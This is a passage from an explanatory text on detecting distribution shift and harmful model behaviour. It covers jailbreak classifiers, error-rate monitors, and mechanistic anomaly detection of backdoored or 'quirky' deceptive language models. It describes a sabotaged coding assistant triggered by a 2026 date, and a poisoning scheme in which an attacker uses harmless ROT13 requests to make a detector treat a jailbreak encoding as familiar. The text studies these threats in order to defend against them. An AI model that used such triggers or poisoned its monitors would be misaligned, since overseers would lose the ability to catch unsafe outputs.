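A single round of new examples may not be enough when the inputs keep changing. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) showed how far detectors can deteriorate, using network traffic recorded at Kyoto University between 2006 and 2015. Much of it came from honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attackers). They trained detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other records from those years and on two later periods. The table gives AUC × 100 for four of the 11 detectors.

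| Detector | Basis of its score | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Distance from a centre in learned features | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a record is from its neighbours | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a record | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
| COPOD | How extreme the values of its features are | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |

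By 2014–2015, the first three detectors were rating ordinary traffic as more unusual than attacks. One likely cause was the growth of DNS traffic, which computers use to look up internet addresses, from a 4% share in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Attacks in these years also resembled the normal traffic of the training years. Testing the detectors only on held-out records from 2006–2010 would not have revealed this problem.

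The researchers also compared three ways of training a detector as each year's data arrived: training a new model on all the data so far, continuing to train the old model on the latest year, and training a new model on the latest year while making its predictions resemble the old model's. The last method, called distillation, scored over 3% better on average. But all three were trained only on data through 2010 and tested on data from 2011–2015, so the comparison doesn't show how well a detector would do if it were kept up to date.

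A more recent experiment tests continued updating, although with a classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks instead of a shift detector. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

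They then retrained the classifier every week on its own labels. If it judged a new prompt to be a jailbreak, they added the prompt to the training data with that label, without a human check. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

Self-training helped only when the classifier started with enough human labels. When people had labelled only the first week of data, the self-trained classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining. A classifier retrained on human labels every week caught 99.8%. The attacks also changed slowly, and about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity on a website. The self-trained classifier did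 much worse on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the data, catching 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers.

Self-labelling also works poorly when a shift detector rejects too much. If the detector adds only the inputs it accepts, it leaves out the harmless inputs it wrongly rejects. In the Swahili test, it would have added fewer than 2% of the conversations, so a person still has to examine the rejected inputs.

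### How new reference data can hide real problems

Reading a small sample isn't enough to clear a large pool of inputs. If a reviewer reads 20 conversations and finds them all harmless, up to 14% of the pool they came from could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. The builder should therefore admit only the conversations that someone has read. Reviewers also need to understand what they read, which may mean hiring a Swahili speaker for conversations in Swahili.

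An attacker could also exploit this process by supplying some of the added examples. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it, so their results don't measure this risk. It could be serious, because under the formula for added examples, 20 examples weaken the alarm for a shift just as much when they come from an attacker.

Checking each example doesn't fully prevent this. One of MOOD's jailbreaks hides a dangerous request with ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Suppose an attacker first sends hundreds of requests for recipes in the same code. A reviewer decodes them, correctly finds them harmless and adds them to the reference data. The detector then treats the code as familiar, so only the guard model is left to stop a dangerous request in that code.

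Adding examples can even make unrelated inputs look familiar. Mahalanobis distance uses variance, which measures spread in both directions, so adding many genuine applicants with unusually high incomes also makes unusually low incomes look less suspicious.

A detector can miss gradual changes if its builder keeps replacing the reference data. Suppose a failing sensor drifts by 0.09 standard deviations a month, the tolerance is 0.1, and each month's accepted data become the reference for the next. No monthly comparison exceeds the tolerance, but after a year the readings are 1.08 standard deviations from where they began. Also comparing each month's data with the original data would expose the drift in the second month, when the difference reaches 0.18.

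Discarding old data can bring back false alarms. If the wildlife camera's reference data cover only the last three months, the detector may flag the first snow every winter. Keeping verified examples from earlier seasons is safer, unless they no longer count as normal.

### A procedure for admitting examples

The following steps address these risks.

1. **Choose a context that needs correcting.** Group recent false alarms by language, device, software version and so on. Before going further, check that the model itself works well in the context.
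2. **Collect examples from many sources.** Take them from different people and days, and limit how many any one account can contribute. Include inputs that the detector accepted as well as those it flagged.
3. **Have people check every example.** Two reviewers who understand the material should judge the input and the model's response separately, without seeing the detector's score. Leave out any example on which they disagree.
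4. **Hold some examples back.** Use one group to update the reference data and another to measure false alarms, and keep examples from the same person in the same group.
5. **Find harmful examples in the same context.** For Swahili, these could be translations of known unsafe conversations, plus some that a Swahili speaker has written. For a new camera, they could be photographs taken with a damaged lens.
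6. **Update a copy of the detector.** Try several sizes of addition, such as 20, 100 and 500 examples, and set the threshold again on familiar harmless data. Measure the false-alarm rate in both the new and the old contexts, and count how many harmful examples the whole system catches in each.
7. **Apply limits chosen in advance.** For example, the builder might require a false-alarm rate below 2% in the new context and allow recall there to fall by no more than one percentage point. The test sets must be large enough to measure such differences.
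8. **Keep a way back.** Record where each example came from and who approved it. Save the old detector, and continue to compare new data with the original reference data so that slow changes remain visible.

If the detector starts missing harmful examples at step 6, the builder can keep the new context's reference data separate instead of adding it to the common pool. The detector can then accept ordinary Swahili without accepting more unusual English. If it still misses harmful Swahili conversations, the builder needs to train the guard model on Swahili before removing the alarm.

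## Watching the model's errors and reasons instead of the input's appearance

Each remedy so far compares inputs with reference data. A monitor can instead track the model's errors on those inputs. If loan applications from day 730 carry a new date but the model predicts repayment as accurately as before, a monitor that counts mistakes raises no alarm. This also avoids the dispute over whether covariate shift deserves an alarm, because a shift matters here only if it increases errors.

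### Alarms that require an increase in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test of this kind. Let $R_S$ be the model's error rate on reference data, $R_T$ its error rate on new data, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the builder is willing to accept. The test compares

$$H_0:\ R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ R_T>R_S+\varepsilon$$

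Neither error rate is known exactly, so the monitor calculates an upper bound $U$ on $R_S$ from a labelled sample and, after each new label, a lower bound $L_t$ on $R_T$. It raises an alarm when $L_t>U+\varepsilon$.

If the shift is harmless, the monitor can raise an alarm only when one of the bounds is wrong, meaning $U$ is below the true $R_S$ or $L_t$ is at some point above the true $R_T$. If the builder limits the chance of each mistake to 0.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

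The second bound has to hold at every step at once, which ordinary confidence bounds don't do. Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary 90% bound as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, and the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. A bound based on betting, as the robot detector described earlier was, kept that chance at or below 10%.

Suppose the loan model misjudges 10% of reference applications, the upper bound on that error rate is 12%, and the lender accepts an increase of five percentage points. The monitor then raises an alarm only once the lower bound on the new error rate exceeds 17%. If the true rate jumps to 25%, an ordinary bound would typically pass 17% after about 110 labels, but if the rate rises only to 18%, it would need about 5,700. A bound that holds at every step is wider and takes longer. At a true rate of 16%, the monitor will probably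 never raise an alarm, although the six-point increase exceeds the lender's tolerance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related detector whose expected delay also depends inversely on how much the shift increases the model's loss.

Podkopaev and Ramdas ran their test on a network trained on clean handwritten digits. They fed the network altered digits in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10%, and repeated this 50 times for each alteration. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause harm, but moving them to one side did, although that looks like the mildest change to a person. They also tested a classifier of small photographs that gives a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused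 an alarm. A detector of visual differences could easily have ranked these changes differently.

### Averages that hide harm

When the error rate changes over time, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long record of good performance can hide a recent failure. If the loan model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 334 days to pass 15%.

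Podkopaev and Ramdas's solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ steps, or 1,000 days with one batch a day and $\delta=0.001$.

An overall error rate, like an overall false-alarm rate, can hide a failure in one context. To catch failures in each language, for example, a builder needs a separate monitor for each, with the permitted false-alarm probability divided among the monitors.

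### When labels arrive late or never

The test still works if labels arrive late, but the alarm is late too. If it takes two years to learn whether someone has repaid a loan, the monitor reports on decisions from two years ago.

Late labels can also cause false alarms if the builder uses them as soon as they arrive. In the first few months after a loan, the only known outcomes are early defaults. The model approved all of those loans, so every early label is a mistake and the measured error rate is 100%. The lender should wait until it knows the outcomes of a whole month's loans before calculating the error rate. Even then, it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the monitor covers only approvals.

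Where labels are expensive rather than late, a second model can supply approximate ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i\right)$$

The first term is the second model's estimate of the error rate on $N$ inputs without true labels. The second term corrects this estimate using $n$ inputs that people have also checked, where $\ell_i$ is 1 if people found a mistake and $\tilde\ell_i$ is 1 if the second model flagged one.

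Suppose a second model checks 10,000 of a guard model's decisions and marks 8% as wrong. On another 100 decisions, reviewers find 12 mistakes and the second model marks nine of them. The estimated error rate is $8\%+12\%-9\%=11\%$. Its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the reviewers' 100 labels alone, so the monitor can detect a given increase in errors sooner.

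The correction removes the second model's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad that model is. A poor second model only makes the estimate noisier, and the builder can give that model less weight. The false-alarm guarantee is therefore as strong as with true labels alone, but the method needs some true labels in every round from inputs typical of that round.

If true labels never arrive, such a guarantee requires further assumptions. The paper notes that label-free methods rely on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which are hard to check. These assumptions could fail just when the monitor is needed, as with the skin photographs, on which a classifier can be confident and wrong.

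### Correcting for a harmless change in the inputs

Other tests use the size of each error instead of the overall error rate. They rank each new error among earlier ones and raise an alarm if the ranks stop looking random. These tests can detect a change quickly, but the change may be harmless. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, they behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one.

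In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) adapted these tests to allow for mild changes in the inputs. One of their examples is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age. Young adults have a lower and more predictable risk, so if more of them come to the hospital, the model's errors will tend to shrink and an alarm would be pointless.

WATCH gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. If no two errors are exactly equal, the rank of a new error $s_{\text{new}}$ is

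$$p=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1\{s_i>s_{\text{new}}\}+u\,w_{\text{new}},\qquad w(x)\propto\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}$$

Here $s_i$ are the earlier errors, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The function $f(x)$ is how common patients like $x$ were before, and $g(x)$ is how common they are now. A classifier estimates the ratio by learning to tell old inputs from new ones. If only the mix of patients has changed, the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. WATCH bets against this, and an alarm when its stake has grown a hundredfold has at most a 1% chance of being false. (An earlier version of the paper left out an assumption that the proof needs. The corrected version adds it, and the experiments are unaffected.)

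A second monitor tracks only the inputs and turns on the weighting when they change. If both monitors raise an alarm, the new patients probably differ too much for weighting to correct, for example because they are much older. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the link between inputs and answers has probably changed, for example because a new microbe is especially dangerous to children.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on a survey of medical expenditure. The model gave each answer as a range meant to include the true value 90% of the time. After the 500th of 3,000 new records, they changed the mix of people in a way that made the unweighted ranges correct more often. The unweighted test still raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed the ranges, kept them correct about 90% of the time and raised no alarm.

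They also changed the relation between inputs and answers, then counted how many records arrived before each monitor detected the change. The table gives averages over 200 runs. In the second and third columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, the average number of records before a false alarm must be at least 20,000.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, average limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average limit |
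|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the stricter limit, but under the weaker one the two methods were close on two of the three datasets. The comparison also gives more weight to speed than to certainty about harm. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen, while WATCH can also raise one because its classifier estimated the weights badly. WATCH can also react to an improvement, because it bets on unusually small errors as well as large ones.

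WATCH uses the inputs to calculate its weights, so a timestamp can still disable it. If the classifier has the date as a feature, it can separate every new record from every old one, and nearly all the weight goes to the new record itself. The formula then gives $p\approx u$, a random number unrelated to the model's errors, and the monitor can't detect anything. The builder should keep the date out of both the classifier and the input monitor.

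### Asking why the model gave an answer

Error monitors need someone to recognise a mistake, which is hard when a wrong answer looks right. Paul Christiano proposed an approach for such cases in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output can't be trusted.

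His example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. On the trusted data, whenever the diamond appears on camera, it really is in the vault. The proposal has two steps:

1. Find what inside the model explains its normal behaviour on the trusted data. Here the explanation might be that the model represents a solid object that stays where it is and reflects light into the cameras.
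2. For each new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the output. If a thief will replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the predicted picture is the same, but the original explanation no longer applies because the object did not stay in place.

This approach differs from ordinary shift detection because it examines how the model processes an input rather than how unusual the input looks. ARC notes that a model might behave normally on outliers and abnormally on inputs that look innocuous.

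A shift detector that reacts to the year can't distinguish a safe coding assistant from the one sabotaged to insert security holes when a prompt is dated 2026. An ideal mechanistic detector would accept the safe assistant's code for 2026, because the assistant produces it in the same way as before, and flag the sabotaged assistant's code, because a different mechanism produces it.

No such ideal detector exists. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of "explanation" and that, even with one, it might be impossible to find explanations for a model's behaviour. Experiments so far have used simpler measures instead of explanations.

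### Models trained to answer Bob wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. The researchers built 12 such tasks and trained eight models on each.

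Their detector used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to judge whether an answer is true. They trained one probe per layer, using only Alice's easy questions, and combined the outputs into one list of numbers per question. The detector scored each question by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the lists for Alice's easy questions.

They then tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Both sets are harder than the reference data, so a detector that reacted only to difficulty would do no better than guessing. This comparison is therefore a much better test for over-rejection than comparing new failures with familiar harmless inputs.

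The average AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most arithmetic tasks and weaker on a few others, such as naming the author of a book (0.72 to 0.88).

However, as with the tissue slides from new hospitals, a high AUC doesn't rule out over-rejection. A threshold set on Alice's easy questions could still flag every hard question that the model answers honestly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold, and they don't report a false-alarm rate.

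The names are another weakness. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name, even if the model answered both kinds of prompt in the same way. The name is a context feature that separates the two test sets as completely as a timestamp would.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) corrected this by using 16 names for people who receive correct answers and 16 for people who receive wrong ones. The trusted data contained four names from the first group, and the test used the other 12 from that group and 12 from the second, so every name in the test was new to the detector, whether or not the answer was normal. For Mistral 7B, one of the two models studied, the extra names improved detection with Mahalanobis distance on only one task and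 often made it much worse.

They tried many kinds of detector, and none worked across all models and tasks. The table gives the AUC averaged over their detectors for the six tasks where both models had learned to treat the two groups differently.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a city's population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
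| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic, but on reviews they performed close to chance for both models. The population result needs caution because the correct answer was always "yes" for Alice's easy questions and always "no" for her hard ones. This made the shift much larger than the researchers intended.

Adding more detectors of the same kind is unlikely to help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the AUCs of two other activation-based detectors, so all three mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer correlated less with the activation-based ones (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

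Some detectors could also learn from unlabelled test questions, and the best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a low-stakes setting, where a builder can collect failures as they occur and gradually improve the detector. Learning from test questions is less useful when the first failure could be serious.

### Comparing inputs by the parameters they depend on

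Activation-based detectors can miss harmful behaviour if an attacker makes it produce normal-looking activations. They can also reject harmless inputs, because harmless context can produce unusual activations, as it did in the safe Swahili conversations.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare inputs by how their losses change rather than by their activations. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and record how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the new input. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The true answer to the new input is unknown, so they calculate its loss as if the model's original answer were correct.

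Suppose four random changes give a trusted example losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, so the model probably handles both in the same way. An input with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. In general, the score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

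where $z_i$ are the trusted examples, $w$ are the randomly changed parameters and $\hat y$ is the model's original answer. A low score is a sign of an anomaly. For image classifiers, the researchers got better results by averaging within each class and using the highest average, because a normal photograph of a cat only has to resemble the trusted cats.

Tests of the method focused mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates. On image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, even when the attacker had disguised the activations.

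These results are much stronger than those on the quirky models, but they come from different tests and don't show how the method treats harmless changes of context. Keenan and colleagues present early evidence that the method also detects out-of-distribution images. They count this as an advantage, but it could lead to over-rejection, because the model may handle some of those images well.

Their explanation of why the method works suggests how false alarms could arise. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it tends to rely on parameters that can change without affecting the trusted examples. But if all the trusted examples are in English, the parameters a model uses only for Swahili can also change without affecting them. A harmless Swahili conversation might then have a low correlation with every trusted example. Adding Swahili examples to the trusted set might fix this,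 but someone would have to test it.

### Choosing between them

Error monitors have the better guarantees, but they can't prevent the first mistakes. Suppose reviewers check 1% of the coding assistant's programs for security holes, and the monitor needs 100 checked programs to detect the change in 2026. By then the assistant will have written about 10,000 programs, and people may be using many of the unsafe ones. This delay may be acceptable for a wildlife camera that mistakes a few wolves for dogs. Error monitors also measure the model's overall performance, so users can't use them to check whether a particular answer is safe.

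A mechanistic detector could flag the first unsafe program before anyone runs it. But whatever it measures in place of an explanation may still respond to the date, and the evidence so far doesn't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary inputs in a new context. A builder can measure this rate by changing only the date, as in the earlier audit. The builder gives a model without the backdoor the same harmless tasks dated 2025 and 2026, and counts how many of each the detector flags.

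## Acting on a flagged input without refusing it

Even a well-tested detector will flag some harmless inputs, and the harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. A good applicant loses a loan if the lender's system rejects every flagged application, but may only have to wait a day if the system sends the application to a loan officer.

### Four responses to a flag

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
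|---|---|---|
| Answer with a warning | A user who can check the answer, and mistakes that someone can undo | No person reads the answer, or warnings appear so often that people ignore them |
| Ask a person | Someone who knows what to do and can reply in time | There are more questions than the staff can answer |
| Take a safe fallback action | An action that is safe wherever the flag might occur | The fallback has its own dangers, such as stopping a car on a motorway |
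| Refuse | Little harm from giving no answer | The request is urgent and the user has no alternative |

The best choice depends on how often flags are correct and what each outcome costs. In the earlier example of a service with a million daily inputs, about one flag in 223 was correct. If answering a harmful input costs \$500 on average, answering a flagged one costs about $500/223$, or \$2.24. A reviewer who charges \$5 per question would cost more than that, so a warning is enough. If the harm is \$50,000, answering costs about \$224 per flagged input, so the reviewer is worth paying. Refusing makes sense only if turning a user away costs less than \$5, or if no reviewer can reply in time.

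Averages like these are less helpful when a single mistake could be irreparable. A self-driving car, for example, can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how an agent can avoid such mistakes by asking a mentor for help, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs and reusing the answers

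The agent starts with no knowledge. For each new input it does the following:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on what the mentor has said so far.
2. The agent looks through its stored answers for inputs where the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the closest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a radius $\varepsilon$, or if there is no such input, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and stores the answer.
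4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random moments to give the learning algorithm more examples.

Reusing an answer is safe only if knowledge transfers between similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ on input $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action. The assumption is that for some constant $L$,

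$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's action for $x$ and the action the mentor chose for another input $x'$. If $L$ is 0.05 and the two inputs are 0.1 apart, reusing the action from $x'$ for $x$ adds at most 0.005 to the chance of catastrophe.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own right answer, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the next. With a million inputs, 1,000 questions, 30,000 sections and $L=1$, the agent never asks about at least 29,000 of the sections and can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds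 a risk of about 1 in 120,000 on average, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

The mentor's decisions therefore also have to follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. For some families, the inputs must also be reasonably spread out. Under these conditions, the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, is guaranteed to go to zero as the number of inputs $T$ grows, and so is the share of inputs it asks the mentor about.

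### Why the guarantees hold

The proof multiplies the number of wrong proposals by the loss from each. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a more general version, stated below without constants and logarithms.

With $k$ random questions, the learning algorithm makes about $T/k$ wrong proposals. The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the mentor chose the same action for some input within $\varepsilon$, so by local generalisation each one costs at most $L\varepsilon$. The total extra risk is therefore at most about

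$$\frac{T}{k}\times L\varepsilon$$

For inputs with $n$ features, the paper sets $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The total is then $L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which shrinks as $T$ grows.

The total number of questions is the sum of the $k$ random ones, at most one for each wrong proposal, and those needed to cover the range of inputs. The number needed to cover the range grows in proportion to $(D/\varepsilon)^n$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs.

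With one feature and 10,000 inputs, this gives 1,000 random questions, a radius of 0.01 and about 10 wrong proposals, for a total extra risk of about $0.1L$. With 100 million inputs, the agent asks a million random questions, which is 1% of the inputs instead of 10%, and the extra risk falls to $0.01L$. The missing constants could be large, so these figures show only how the quantities scale.

The 2025 paper also covers the case where actions affect what happens later and one bad choice could leave the agent stuck for good. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same position. With the same algorithm, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero as $T$ grows.

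Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It is slow to compute, and the number of questions barely falls when inputs have many features. With 20 features, as in the loan example, and 100 million inputs, the formula for $k$ gives random questions on about 64% of them. An initial set of examples could reduce this a lot. The algorithm is also only guaranteed to get results close to the mentor's, so an agent with a careless mentor may be careless too.

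### What a date does to the number of questions

Suppose an agent receives one input a day, with a single relevant feature between 0 and 1, and the radius is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the agent compares each input with all its stored answers, whatever the action, and asks no random questions. Any two inputs it asks about must then be more than 0.1 apart. Eleven such inputs would span more than 1, so the agent asks at most ten times, however long it runs.

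Now add a date that advances by 0.2 a day. Two inputs that arrive $j$ days apart are separated by

$$\sqrt{(x-x')^2+(0.2j)^2}\ \ge\ 0.2\ >\ 0.1$$

No stored answer is ever close enough to use, even if today's input is otherwise identical to yesterday's, so the agent asks 365 questions every year.

Without the date, the full algorithm asks somewhat more than ten questions. It compares an input only with stored answers that match the proposed action, so it may ask twice about nearly the same input. For example, if the mentor said "approve" at 0.50 and the learning algorithm proposes "reject" at 0.52, the agent asks again unless there is a stored "reject" nearby. With two actions, it can ask up to ten questions for each action when the proposals are right, plus one for each wrong proposal, but this limit also disappears when the date is included.

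This is consistent with the theorem. After $T$ days the dates alone span almost $0.2T$, so with two features the $(D/\varepsilon)^2$ in the bound grows with the square of $T$. The bound soon exceeds the number of inputs and no longer limits how many questions the agent asks. The safety guarantee still holds, since an agent that asks every day does whatever the mentor does, but the agent never becomes self-sufficient.

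Rescaling the date makes the agent ask less often, but it still asks. If the date advances by 0.001 a day, each answer expires after 100 days. A lender might want old answers to expire because lending conditions change, but then the lender should choose the period for that reason instead of letting the date's units determine it.

### Choosing the measure

Leaving the date out limits the agent to ten questions, but it can hide a change that matters. Suppose a new lending law takes effect and some applications the mentor used to approve are now illegal. Without the date, an application from after the change can be at distance zero from one before it. Local generalisation then requires the old answer to be exactly as safe as the new one, which is false for any value of $L$. The agent would keep using the old answers without asking.

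A better distance measure replaces the date with a feature that is 0 under the old law and 1 under the new one. The two laws are then 1 apart, so no answer carries over from one to the other. Under the simplified rule, the agent asks at most ten questions under each law. The builder has to know about the new law to do this, as in the earlier discussion of which changes should raise an alarm.

Ordinary measurements can cause the same difficulty. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, two spots on either side of that limit could need different treatment however close they were in size. The measure would then have to place them far apart.

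The agent doesn't need an explicit list of features if it can get the distance from an input to the nearest stored input. The 2024 paper suggests that an OOD detector's score could serve as this distance. However, the guarantees require exact distances, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect OOD detector. We don't yet know whether existing detectors' scores correspond to a useful kind of similarity. Mahalanobis distance, for example, would again cause problems with dates and with fields that hardly varied in the reference data.

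A builder can at least test whether a proposed measure places inputs too close together or too far apart. To check for the first problem, the builder takes several hundred inputs that the mentor has already judged and looks at the pairs that lie within the radius of each other. If using one input's answer for the other would often be unsafe, the measure is missing something relevant. To check for the second, the builder changes only the date on some inputs, as in the earlier audit. If the changed copies fall outside the radius, the agent will ask unnecessary questions.

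### Translating an unfamiliar input into familiar ones

Another option is to replace an unfamiliar input with familiar ones that call for the same action. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) tried this early on in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, using a small robot car that had to avoid collisions. They illustrate over-rejection with a robot that was trained in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. A detector would flag the change at once, although the ceiling's colour doesn't affect where the walls are.

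They trained a variational autoencoder on familiar images. One of its two networks compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds an image from such a list. Because the second network has learned to produce only familiar images, it tends to rebuild a black ceiling as a white one. For each new image, the system generates several familiar-looking candidates and uses each one to predict how soon the car will crash.

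It needs several candidates because the best guess could be badly wrong. If a car meets a foreign traffic sign and translates it into the sign for "go" when it means "stop", it will probably crash. If some candidates say "go" and others "stop", the disagreement is a reason to be careful. The robot car asks for human help when

$$\text{mean}-\beta\times\text{standard deviation}<2\text{ seconds}$$

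where the mean and standard deviation are those of the predicted times to a crash, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the car is. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and four candidates all give four seconds. The result is 4, so the car drives on. If they give 7, 7, 1 and 1 seconds, the mean is still 4 but the standard deviation is 3. The result is 1, so the car asks for help.

The researchers trained the system on about 53,000 short drives in one building and tested it on about 29,000 in another. They assumed that human help always prevents a crash. The table gives the percentage of crashes avoided when the car drives itself for a given share of the time.

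| Reason for asking for help | 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image looks unfamiliar | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| One network predicts a crash | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| One network, with translated images | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Several networks predict or disagree about a crash | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Several networks, with translated images | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

Asking for help whenever an image looked unfamiliar was worse than asking at random, since a car that asked at random half the time would avoid about half its crashes. Translation usually helped, but only by a point or two in these rows, and it made results slightly worse at 90% with several networks. Most of the benefit came from predicting crashes instead of measuring unfamiliarity.

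McAllister and colleagues expect the first network to filter out features that hardly varied in training, whereas Mahalanobis distance magnifies them. This filtering is useful for a ceiling colour or a software version, but it could also erase a new obstacle from the picture. In a simulation, the system did become more uncertain when a traffic cone was in view, although its training had included no cones. The researchers don't guarantee that this will always happen, because the first network also has to process unfamiliar images.

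For a loan application, translation could simply mean replacing the date with one from the reference year, which effectively removes the feature. For a Swahili conversation, the system could produce several English translations and have a guard model judge each one. If the judgements differed, the system could ask a Swahili speaker.

### Asking for help in a video game

Real agents may not detect the feature that matters, unlike theoretical agents that can measure distances perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level in training but could be anywhere in the test, where the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent has learned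 a goal that matched the intended one in training but not afterwards.

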